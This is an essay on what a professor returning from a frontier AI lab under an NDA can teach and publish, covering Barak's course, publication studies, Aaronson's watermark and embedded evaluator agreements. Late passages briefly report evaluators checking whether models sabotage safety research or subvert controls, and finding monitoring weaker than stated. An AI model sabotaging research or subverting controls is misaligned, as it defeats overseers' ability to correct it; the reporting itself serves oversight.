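Students gain most from having her as a teacher when she covers the material in the third column. Anyone can assign a system card, but an experienced evaluator notices when it gives a score without the number of attempts, or when the lab tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. She can teach students to check for both. These are habits of her profession, so she may use them even though she improved them through confidential work.

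A professor's judgement about her old lab becomes riskier to share with students as it gets more specific. She can tell them to be suspicious of a low score from a single attempt, because that advice applies to every lab. But if she says that a particular score in her old lab's model card is too low, they will assume that she has seen a higher one. Suppose she knows that the lab ran a test three times and published only the most reassuring result. She cannot tell the class, but presenting the number as solid evidence would mislead them. She could use another lab's card for the exercise, and if a student brings up her old lab's card, she should say that she will not assess it.

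Students will also ask how her former lab did things. In a single talk she can refuse a few questions, but over a semester the class can compare her answers. If she says "no, we never did that" in the second week and "I can't discuss that" in the fifth, the second answer sounds like a yes. So she needs to refuse all questions about the lab's unpublished work, even those with harmless answers, and to explain this policy on the first day.

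A professor who gives students a list of suggested experiments may include ones she knows will work and omit ones she saw fail at the lab. Students can avoid this by choosing a published result and trying to reproduce it with a public model. Many of their attempts will fail, and they can discuss those failures freely because they found them themselves.

### Advice that gives a secret away

Suppose the professor saw a method fail at the lab, and a doctoral student now plans to use it. If she tells him only that she would pick something else, he may still infer that the method failed there, even though she has stated no fact about the lab.

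When a supervisor who has worked at a frontier lab advises a student against a method, how much he learns about the lab's results depends on how often she discourages proposals. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab tried the method and failed. He assumes that she would certainly discourage him in that case, and that otherwise she discourages one proposal in five for ordinary reasons. After she advises against the method, the chance that the lab saw it fail is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. If she normally discourages only one proposal in twenty, the chance is about 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why a usually encouraging supervisor reveals more by advising against a method than a supervisor who criticises everything.

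The professor can also reveal information by not objecting. If the student is sure that she would warn him about a method that had failed at the lab, he can conclude from her approval that it did not fail there. To reveal nothing, she would have to give the advice she would have given if she had never taken the job. She probably cannot do this reliably, because after two years she no longer knows what she would have thought.

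A professor who steers a student away from an idea can reveal a secret, but usually only a vague version of it. The student suspects that something failed but doesn't know which models the lab used, how long it tried or why it gave up. A lab would find it hard to persuade a court that she had disclosed a trade secret. Her contract's ban on using confidential information is a bigger problem. She also reveals more if several students compare notes and find that she has discouraged every version of the same idea.

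Unexplained advice is also a problem academically. The student's committee will ask why he dropped the obvious method, and he can't write in his thesis that his supervisor seemed doubtful. UC Davis gives students the right to discuss their progress freely, but a student can't make much use of that right if he doesn't know the reason for a main decision in his project. Stanford's test of whether everyone in a group can take full part covers the same problem in principle, although it was written for confidential data and nobody is likely to apply it to a supervisor's hunches.

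A sensible rule is for the professor to advise against a method only for reasons the student could put in his thesis. She might point to a published paper in which a similar method failed, or calculate that the experiment needs more computing power than the university has. If she can find no such reason, a colleague who has never worked at the lab could advise him on the method instead. The colleague might well approve a project that wastes a year of the student's time, but the student would have chosen it on evidence he could see.

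A professor should be as careful about encouraging a student's project as about discouraging it. If she is oddly confident about an unlikely idea, the student may guess that she learned at the lab that it works. If the experiment then succeeds, the lab has more reason to complain than if she had only steered him away from a failure.

Read literally, Nebraska's rule against thesis topics that confidentiality agreements "might" affect would prevent much of this, because the professor's NDA might affect almost any topic in AI evaluation. A university that applied the rule strictly to personal NDAs would stop her from supervising theses in the field it hired her to teach.

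### Boaz Barak's course at Harvard

Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in the autumn of 2025. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), he described himself as part-time at Harvard and part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. His case differs from the professor's because he had not left the lab.

The syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) draws on public material. For the class on how labs train models, students read papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guest speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and two organisations that study AI safety outside the big labs, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The syllabus discloses Barak's job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest and invites students to raise concerns with him, his staff or the university. It also says he would count it as a success if graduates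 went to work for OpenAI's competitors. It doesn't mention any subject that confidentiality would keep him from discussing.

Barak could teach a great deal without covering such subjects. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), his introduction for prospective students, lists about twenty open questions, including how to find early signs of a catastrophic risk and which safety methods work better as models become more capable. He also wanted students to ask whether each danger would get better or worse as AI systems grew. His work at OpenAI may have partly shaped his judgement about which questions to choose, but asking them in class reveals nothing about that work.

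Barak acknowledged that his job influenced the course in other ways. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he knew its published methods better than other companies'. After a class in which students wrote their own rules for how a model should behave, he also said the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's rules. No contract is known to have restricted him from taking such ideas from Harvard to the lab, though confidentiality presumably limited what he could bring from the lab to Harvard.

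Applicants to the course had to reproduce a published finding called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on a narrow task starts to behave badly in general. Students later reproduced another paper with a small change, then completed a final project. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people filled in the interest form and argues that universities can usefully check how robust published safety results are and what the papers leave unstated. A returning professor could lead such work without using her lab's secrets, as long as they did not influence which papers she chose.

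Some groups also presented small experiments in class, including approaches that had failed. Barak thought that hearing about dead ends might be even more useful to researchers than finished work. If he is right, NDAs keep especially useful knowledge out of the classroom. Student experiments replace only a little of it, because a class with $500 per project cannot reproduce failures that took a lab months of work on its largest models.

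In Harvard's evaluations (2025), students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, against 3.99 for the department. One student wrote that it gave them more of a sense of the conversations inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Another complained that it took the industry's safety work "as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the guest speakers. Both could be right, because a course that relies on lab staff and lab papers can show students how people at the labs think while giving them little help in disagreeing.

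The second student also objected that Harvard recorded almost every class and put it on YouTube, which discouraged controversy. That seems to have been a minority view, since 27 of the 29 students who answered the question felt comfortable expressing their opinions on controversial topics. If a professor has an NDA, a lab's lawyers could watch everything she said in a recorded class, but she could also use the recording to prove what she had not said. The syllabus promised to honour requests from outside speakers not to be recorded. If a guest from her old lab made that request, she should not assume that everything in the talk had become public.

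The course shows that someone with a lab job can teach a popular class from public sources, but not how much Barak left out. He also had advantages that a former employee lacks. While he worked at OpenAI, he could ask colleagues what he was allowed to say and invite them to speak with the company's approval. The professor would have to write to her former employer instead.

Some evidence also suggests that part-time posts are bad for students. Gofman and Jin (2021) found that students founded fewer AI start-ups when more of their university's AI professors left for industry. Follow-up research, described in Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain*, found that splitting time between university and industry had worse effects than leaving completely. The suggested reasons are that the professor is distracted and the university cannot hire a full-time replacement. But the research on departures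 covers 2004 to 2018 and measures start-ups, so it provides little evidence on whether a course like Barak's teaches students more about safety than they would otherwise learn.

### Whether the professors come back

According to 张, Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, and said in July 2026 that departures had risen sharply that year and that the consequences were much more serious than most people realised. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, for example, joined Meta that month, and it was unclear whether he would keep teaching.

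If Gonzalez is right, students lose more when professors never return than when they return bound by NDAs. Even with everything in the table's last column removed from the seminar, students would still learn from an experienced evaluator every week. A professor who stays at the lab can at most visit as a guest speaker.

Many students will eventually work at a lab themselves. According to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited by 爱范儿, about 41% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2011 and about the same share stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% stayed in academia. A student who joins a frontier lab may sign an NDA and learn within the first month what the professor could not say in the seminar. Students who become academics or advise governments will have to rely on what the professor was free to teach them.

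## How much reaches published papers

Academics and officials who never work at a lab mostly have to learn about its safety work from its publications. If labs keep a lot of knowledge secret, we would expect researchers to publish less after joining companies, and two large studies from 2026 found that they do. But people also publish less for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and neither study followed professors who returned to universities.

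### Two studies of researchers who moved

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that academics publish 65% fewer papers after a long-term move to a company. They linked a database of academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records to track the jobs, pay and output of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They compared researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. This is fairer than a comparison with researchers who stayed in their jobs, because both groups were willing to move.

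Researchers who moved to industry averaged about 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year before the move. Three years after it, they were publishing 65% fewer papers and obtaining 530% more patents, relative to the researchers who stayed in academia. For every 100 researchers, that means roughly 135 fewer papers and 32 more patents a year. The estimate for papers is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 71%. The estimate for patents is much less precise, and the data are consistent with anything from about twice to 18 times as many.

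Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, traced the careers of about 150,000 researchers who published between 2000 and 2023 by matching authors at 89 computer science conferences with their online professional profiles. They compared people whose first recorded move was to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with those who first moved to a tenure-track university post. Five years later, the company group was publishing 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The fall was 46% for papers at AI conferences and about 65% for the rest of computer science.

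From these results they estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year because researchers choose the six companies over universities. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation that could be wrong in either direction. If researchers publish more than usual just before a move because they expect companies to recruit them, the later fall in output exaggerates the loss. But the researchers who joined companies had also been increasing their output faster than the others, and if they would have continued to do so at a university, the true loss is larger.

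The steepest fall, about 87%, was in a group of subjects that includes computer security and human-computer interaction, though these researchers had published few such papers before. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that when security researchers join the companies that hold sensitive data, fewer independent people can check how safe the data is. The same concern applies to people who test AI models, but neither study reports results for AI safety separately.

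### What a two-year leave might cost

Suppose the professor published six papers a year before her leave. A 65% fall would mean 3.9 fewer papers a year, or about eight fewer over two years. That estimate is probably too high, because the 65% figure is for the third year after a move. Output falls gradually, presumably because papers that people began at their universities keep coming out for a while.

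| Time since the move | Average fall in papers | Her papers that year |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | 25% | 4.5 |
| One year later | 49% | 3.0 |
| Two years later | 59% | 2.4 |
| Three years later | 65% | 2.1 |

Based on the first two rows, she would publish about 7.5 papers during her leave instead of 12. She might also publish fewer after she returns, because she will have few papers under way that she is free to finish, and a new project can easily take a year to produce a paper.

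But computer science professors write many of their papers with doctoral students. If she keeps supervising hers while she is away, some of those papers will still carry her name. Six papers a year is also nearly three times the study's average, and someone that productive may not follow the average pattern.

### Reasons for publishing less

The studies are a poor guide to what happens to professors who return. Akcigit and colleagues included only those movers to industry who then worked outside universities for four years, so a two-year leave would not qualify. Miserocchi and colleagues' data apparently still counted people who went back to a university as having moved to a company. They give no separate results for such people, although many of the 30% or so who had left industry within five years had presumably gone back to universities.

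Even among people who stay in industry, the fall in papers does not measure secrecy, because universities hire and promote largely on publications, while a company may care more about whether its product works. Researchers who are tired of writing papers are also more likely to take company jobs, and comparing one group of job changers with another does not correct for this.

Akcigit and colleagues see the rise in patents as a shift from open science towards proprietary work. That is true of ownership, since other people may need a licence to use a patented invention, but a patent is a public document. The applicant has to explain the invention well enough for another expert to reproduce it, and patent offices publish most applications after 18 months. A lab that wanted to hide a technique would keep it as a trade secret, which would not show up in either study.

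Papers also differ in value. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the big companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but about 50% more likely, from a very low base, to publish AI work in the top tenth by citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after such a move. Both could be right, since a group can produce a few very successful papers even if its typical paper has got worse. A single paper showing that a widely used safeguard fails could easily be worth more for safety than the four or five the professor did not write.

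Finally, a researcher who joins a frontier lab today may publish even less than these figures suggest. The latest moves to industry in the first study were in 2018, and the same must be true of the second, which needed five years of data after each move. That was before ChatGPT and before Google DeepMind began holding back some papers for six months. The second study covers six companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the first counts any employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals.

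### A survey that asked about withholding

Asking researchers whether they have withheld results, and why, measures secrecy more directly. The best-known survey of this kind is nearly 30 years old and covers a different field. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), by David Blumenthal and colleagues, surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied, about 64% of those contacted.

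About 20% of these scientists said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of results they did not like. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists. Delays were more common among those who did research with companies or were commercialising their own work.

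These figures don't measure how often AI labs withhold findings. The scientists worked at universities, and a patent delay ends once the application is filed, while the professor's NDA has no end date. But academics sometimes hold results back even when their employers expect them to publish, so the lab is not necessarily the cause when a returned professor's work never appears. Nobody seems to have asked professors who returned from frontier labs similar questions.

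### Counting the labs' safety papers

Another approach is to count what the labs themselves publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares research on generative AI by five companies and six leading American universities. It counts 969 papers from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, with at least the OpenAI and Anthropic figures adjusted for co-authors. Other researchers cite the labs' papers heavily, and in safety and reliability research each of the three labs has far more citations than any of the universities.

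A good deal of important safety knowledge is therefore published. However, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. This fits later reports that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, but the fall covers only one year and could have other causes, such as the reorganisation after DeepMind's merger with Google Brain.

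*How much of AI labs research is safety*, a LessWrong post, covers the same three labs up to 2025. It counts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model was used to classify each item as safety work or not, based on its title. The totals are hard to compare because a blog post can be anything from a short announcement to a summary of a long paper. Titles can also mislead, since a method for making a model follow instructions may be presented as safety, a product improvement or both.

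The most useful source for a breakdown by topic is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a report from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It covers papers that the three labs published from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. According to Stein-Perlman's *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, there were 80 such papers, which the report sorts into nine approaches. Two approaches accounted for 0% of the papers: controlling AI systems that might act against their developer's intentions, and preventing harm from interactions between several AI systems.

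An outsider cannot tell whether such a zero means the labs did no work on controlling untrusted models in those years or did some and kept it internal. Every total has the same problem, since 20 safety papers in a year could be most of a lab's finished work or a tenth of it. The nearest thing to an estimate of all the work done is what staff remember, such as Calvin French-Owen's remark that most of OpenAI's safety work "isn't published".

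A count of papers can also make a lab look more secretive than it is. Labs report many dangerous-capability results in system cards, so the professor's evaluations might be made public there without becoming a paper. But a system card rarely gives enough detail for another researcher to repeat the test.

### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He planned to stay a year but stayed two, working mostly from Austin. The record of his work is unusually complete for a returned professor because he has written and spoken about it throughout.

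Scott Aaronson gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* to a student club at his university five months after he started at OpenAI and weeks before ChatGPT came out. He told the students that he was not allowed to discuss some topics, such as "the capabilities of the very latest systems", but that OpenAI was "very happy for me to talk about AI safety". He then described his own projects there.

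His main project was a watermark for text, a hidden statistical signal that lets a company prove later that its model wrote something. It relies on language models picking each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The model gives every candidate for the next token a probability *p*. The system then uses a secret key to turn each candidate, together with the few tokens before it, into a number *r* between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*.

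For example, suppose "big" has a probability of 0.7 and "large" 0.3, and the key gives them the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Then "big" scores about 0.18 and "large" about 0.70, so the system writes "large". The key's numbers differ from sentence to sentence, and over many sentences the system would choose "big" 70% of the time, as it would without a watermark. Readers therefore see no loss of quality.

Someone with the key can detect the watermark without knowing the user's prompt, because the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) for every word. The average per word is 1 in ordinary text and 1.5 where the watermarked model chose between two equally likely words, and the difference adds up over a long passage. If only one word is possible, as after "2 + 2 =", the average stays at 1 and there is no signal.

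Aaronson could explain all of this in public without revealing anything about how OpenAI builds its models. Only the key has to stay secret. He discussed his OpenAI work on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), and watermarking was on the programme for his UT Austin lecture, *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023). He also spoke about the method at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. After his leave ended, he presented it again in the webinar *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (2024).

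Aaronson never published a paper on his watermarking scheme. In May 2023, his slides for *Reform AI Alignment* listed a "non-deployed prototype; paper in preparation". More than three years later, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he admitted that he had "shirked" his duty by never publishing one. He explained that by the time he sat down to write, the field seemed to have absorbed his scheme and moved past it. He did not blame OpenAI's review process or his contract. This is only his account, but he had already made the main idea public, so OpenAI would have gained little by stopping the paper.

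Without a paper, outsiders still lacked some information about the scheme. In 2022 he mentioned that a number called the Euler-Mascheroni constant appears in its analysis. In 2026 a reader of his blog asked why, since there would be no paper to look it up in, and another reader posted an answer from ChatGPT. More importantly, his OpenAI colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the watermark, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a full account of those tests. Other researchers could reconstruct the mathematics from a talk, but not the prototype's performance on OpenAI's own models.

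OpenAI's reasons for not using the watermark became public later, in August 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported on them using internal documents. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes in *4th August 2024*, a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported, by four to one, a tool for detecting AI text. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

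Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* gives technical limitations as another reason. These limitations were real, and Aaronson had discussed them openly. His 2023 slides point out that a student could ask for an essay with "pineapple" between every two words and then delete the pineapples, or ask for it in Spanish and translate it. But in his view, OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor without a watermark. That explanation, and the surveys behind it, would have been useful to legislators in 2023. California later required watermarks for audio and video but not for text.

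Aaronson's idea spread anyway. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) noted that Google published a paper on its own way of watermarking text in October 2024. Aaronson considers Google's method very similar to his. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic announced that it was watermarking Claude's output with a scheme based on Google's, and credited him. Mowshowitz writes in *This is fine* that Aaronson and Kirchner "largely solved" the problem while they were at OpenAI. So Google and Anthropic adopted the safety idea before OpenAI did, although Aaronson developed it at OpenAI while on leave and never wrote it up.

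Aaronson had more freedom than most people in his position. In May 2024, shortly before his leave ended, he told readers of his blog that as far as he knew he had signed neither a non-disparagement agreement nor an NDA that he could not mention. He was a temporary contractor with no equity to lose (Aaronson's *Openness on OpenAI*). He also praised the company, writing that in two years he had never found a room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that the colleagues he met were earnest about getting AI right. He might have found a critical account harder to publish.

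He planned to bring back research problems as well as opinions. In the same post, he said he had already found several questions in theoretical computer science that came from AI safety, including dangerous-capability evaluations, and that he would recruit students to work on them. Students can work on these questions with pencil and paper and publish the answers without OpenAI's permission.

The professor who led evaluations could also bring back questions, but most of her results are about particular models. These results are of little use without the model's name, the test and the score, and her lab may consider all three confidential. If the lab agreed, she could give a lecture on a new way of designing tests, as Aaronson did on his watermark, but she would still need results from public models to show that the method works.

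## Whether the secrecy is justified and how contracts could be narrower

Scott Aaronson could teach his watermark freely because OpenAI lost little when he explained it. The professor's old lab could lose more if she published her results on its models, and a few of those results might help an attacker. The lab therefore has some good reasons to restrict what she shares, but they justify an NDA that covers less information, and for a shorter time, than a typical one.

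### The case for confidentiality

Companies invest more in knowledge that they can keep to themselves. UIDP's *Contract Accord 9* (2019), guidance on confidentiality from an association of universities and companies, explains that a company risks losing its competitive advantage once it shares information with a university, so it may want the information kept secret for ten years or permanently. A lab might spend less on developing new ways to test models if every academic who left could take those methods to a rival.

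A lab has to test its models with or without secrecy, since otherwise it might sell a product that helps someone build a weapon, but it chooses how much to spend beyond the minimum and whom to hire. If visiting professors could publish whatever they saw, the lab would probably hire fewer of them or keep them away from unreleased models, and students might learn less. That is a good argument for protecting this year's methods, but not for protecting them for life, because a test designed for a 2026 model will be worth little to a competitor in 2031.

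Some safety findings could also help attackers or rivals. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Biologists have faced the risk of helping malicious actors for years. In its discussion of publication norms, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, recalls that in 2018 a journal published an account of how scientists had synthesised the horsepox virus, although microbiologists worried that it could help someone bring back smallpox. The professor's results on pathogens could be just as sensitive.

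A company can use danger as an excuse for secrecy. Partnership on AI warns of firms that adopt very restrictive policies in the name of responsibility when they really want to protect intellectual property. Anthropic gives both reasons in one sentence, and a professor whose request it refused might not learn which one applied. But danger can be an excuse in one case and a real reason in another, and the two cases call for different treatment. Waiting for a repair before publishing works for a fault in one company's safeguard, but not for an ability that every strong model has, such as giving useful advice on growing a virus, because nobody can repair that.

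Anthropic's own practice suggests that safety knowledge can often be separated from knowledge that makes models stronger, though secrecy is also defended on the grounds that this is hard. The company does not normally show outside evaluators the internal structure of its models, because that information is risky to leak and usually matters little for assessing danger, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report on Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR. If a model's structure matters so little to its safety, a professor can leave it out of most papers.

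They are much harder to separate when the danger is the speed of AI research, because evidence that a lab is speeding up may also show competitors how to do it. When METR studied this at Anthropic, it found some of the redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what they hid. Even so, a lab can sometimes publish a conclusion safely while withholding the evidence for it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have written that without helping any competitor.

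The last argument for secrecy is that it helps staff speak candidly to each other. A researcher who thinks a launch is premature may say nothing, or avoid writing anything down, if she expects a professor in the meeting to quote her in a lecture, and that would make the lab less safe. However, Anthropic now encourages its staff to talk to METR's evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, even though METR may publish its analysis. Anthropic announced this only in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether staff have become more guarded.

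One fair objection is that Anthropic's staff know that METR may publish, whereas the professor's colleagues thought they were talking to another employee. It would be wrong to change the terms on them afterwards. But this is a reason to keep secret who said what, and it hardly applies to the decision that followed. The objection also weakens with time. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and officials at those meetings still disagree.

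### The case for openness

People outside the labs bear much of the risk. If a model helped someone spread a disease, most of the victims would not have bought shares in the lab or agreed to its experiments. A defender of secrecy could answer that airline passengers rely on inspectors to read the manufacturer's files for them, and that publishing everything would inform attackers as well as potential victims.

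That answer depends on how good the inspectors are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Aviation inspectors have legal powers that do not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Until AI inspectors have similar powers, the public has a stronger claim to hear from people who have seen the evidence.

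Outsiders also cannot check claims about things they cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

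A review METR published on 20 October shows how much difference inside information can make. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed, but mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. After reading the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, METR also judged that the models were more likely to sabotage safety research, in two particular ways, than the public version implied, and that the company's monitoring was weaker (春夏冬).

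Evaluators may not fully replace professors who can talk about their time at a lab. The professor is a weaker source on exact figures, because she relies on memory that nobody else can check, while an evaluator can inspect records. But an evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, during the period it agrees to. The professor spent two years there and saw ordinary days as well, including things nobody would think to put in a briefing, so she may be a better source on how the lab behaves when no visitor is present.

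Society also relies on experts who do not work for the companies they judge. Frazier and Bharat Chandar, who decided against lab jobs and stayed at the University of Texas and Stanford, argue that the power that comes from AI expertise is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Some of their friends and colleagues have left both universities to join it. Frazier and Chandar fear that as professors and students leave, society will lose the expertise to govern what the labs build.

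Their essay is about where experts work, but its argument can also be used to defend NDAs. A professor who returns to a university bound by an NDA is more useful to a legislator than one who never returns. If labs would hire academics only on strict terms, refusing those terms would leave universities with people who have never seen an unreleased model. This defense assumes that there is no option between strict terms and no job. It also overlooks a legislator's need for experts who are independent. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic expects an independent evaluator to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. The professor still has vested equity in her old lab, so she would not meet Anthropic's own standard. A looser NDA would make her more useful to a legislator, but she would also have to sell her shares to meet that standard.

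### Outside evaluators with a right to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed in autumn 2026 to let outsiders see confidential material and publish conclusions about it. These agreements show what a lab will accept when it wants the public to believe those conclusions.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require them to remove information in certain categories, but they may tell readers whether they think a removal was justified. Evaluators at the top level have about the same publication rights as those at the middle level, and their access is similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, METR is the only organisation at the top level.

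METR has six people inside Anthropic, with company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they need special approval to see a model's structure. METR keeps them apart from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The six may publish analyses of risks, incidents and how well safeguards are working. Anthropic cannot veto these analyses, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that the company itself decides whether something falls into a category it may remove.

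A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

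| Agreement | Who publishes | What the company may remove | What readers may learn about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, without approval | Information in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what fits | What access METR really had, and whether it thinks a removal was justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions |
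| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce, which has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Accounts of Anthropic's terms with METR mention no such right. Two other OpenAI restrictions matter to anyone hoping to copy these agreements. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results on models that exist only inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,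 which can also hear disputes about redactions.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise.

These terms are better than those evaluators had a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. That summer, SecureBio, which works on biological risks and so is closest to the professor's field, reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, but 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic could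 have blocked or cut the review.

How a company uses its powers can matter more than how broad they are. METR's October review was also done under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any part, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR had somewhat more protection in its November study of Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, and it cut most of the key evidence. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that Anthropic is more relaxed about criticism of its safeguards than about information that would help a rival go faster. Neither case tested the narrower redaction rights that Anthropic described in October.

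### How far a professor resembles an evaluator

The professor and an evaluator from METR have seen similar material, and both have promised to protect it. If a lab can let METR publish an analysis of an incident, it is hard to see why the professor must keep her account of the same incident secret for ever, since it poses no greater danger to the public.

A lab could point to some real differences, though. It chose to invite METR, it knows which six people have access, and it can withhold architectural details from them. The professor was an employee and probably learned things that an evaluator never would. She may also have had different aims from METR's staff, who go in openly to assess the company.

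Other differences favour giving the professor more freedom. An evaluator can check facts in the company's systems before publishing, and can complain in print if the lab withholds information. The professor no longer has access to the records, so she is less able to reveal anything precise. She also has students, and the evaluator agreements' terms on editorial control over reports offer no help in deciding whether to tell a doctoral student that his method will fail.

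Money complicates both positions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Still, the professor's financial interest lasts longer than an evaluator's, because she keeps her equity while an evaluator's fee ends with the contract.

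### Five narrower terms

The case for secrecy is strongest for attack details and current training methods. A narrower contract could protect those and leave much of the rest unrestricted. The table applies five possible contract terms to the six kinds of safety knowledge, assuming a lab agrees to each in good faith.

| Kind of knowledge | Carve-out for safety findings | Two-year expiry | Approval by silence | Redaction on named grounds | List at departure |
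|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Already free | Already free | Already free | Already free | Removes doubt about what is public |
| Unpublished results | Frees results about dangers | Frees them late | Frees those in a draft | Frees most scores | Frees listed results |
| Know-how | Frees little | Frees old failures | Little use for advice | Little use for advice | Frees listed methods |
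| Incidents and evaluation details | Frees most | Frees them late | Frees those in a draft | Frees most | Frees what the lab will list |
| Internal decisions | Frees those about safety | Frees them late | Frees those in a draft | Frees most, without names | Frees little |
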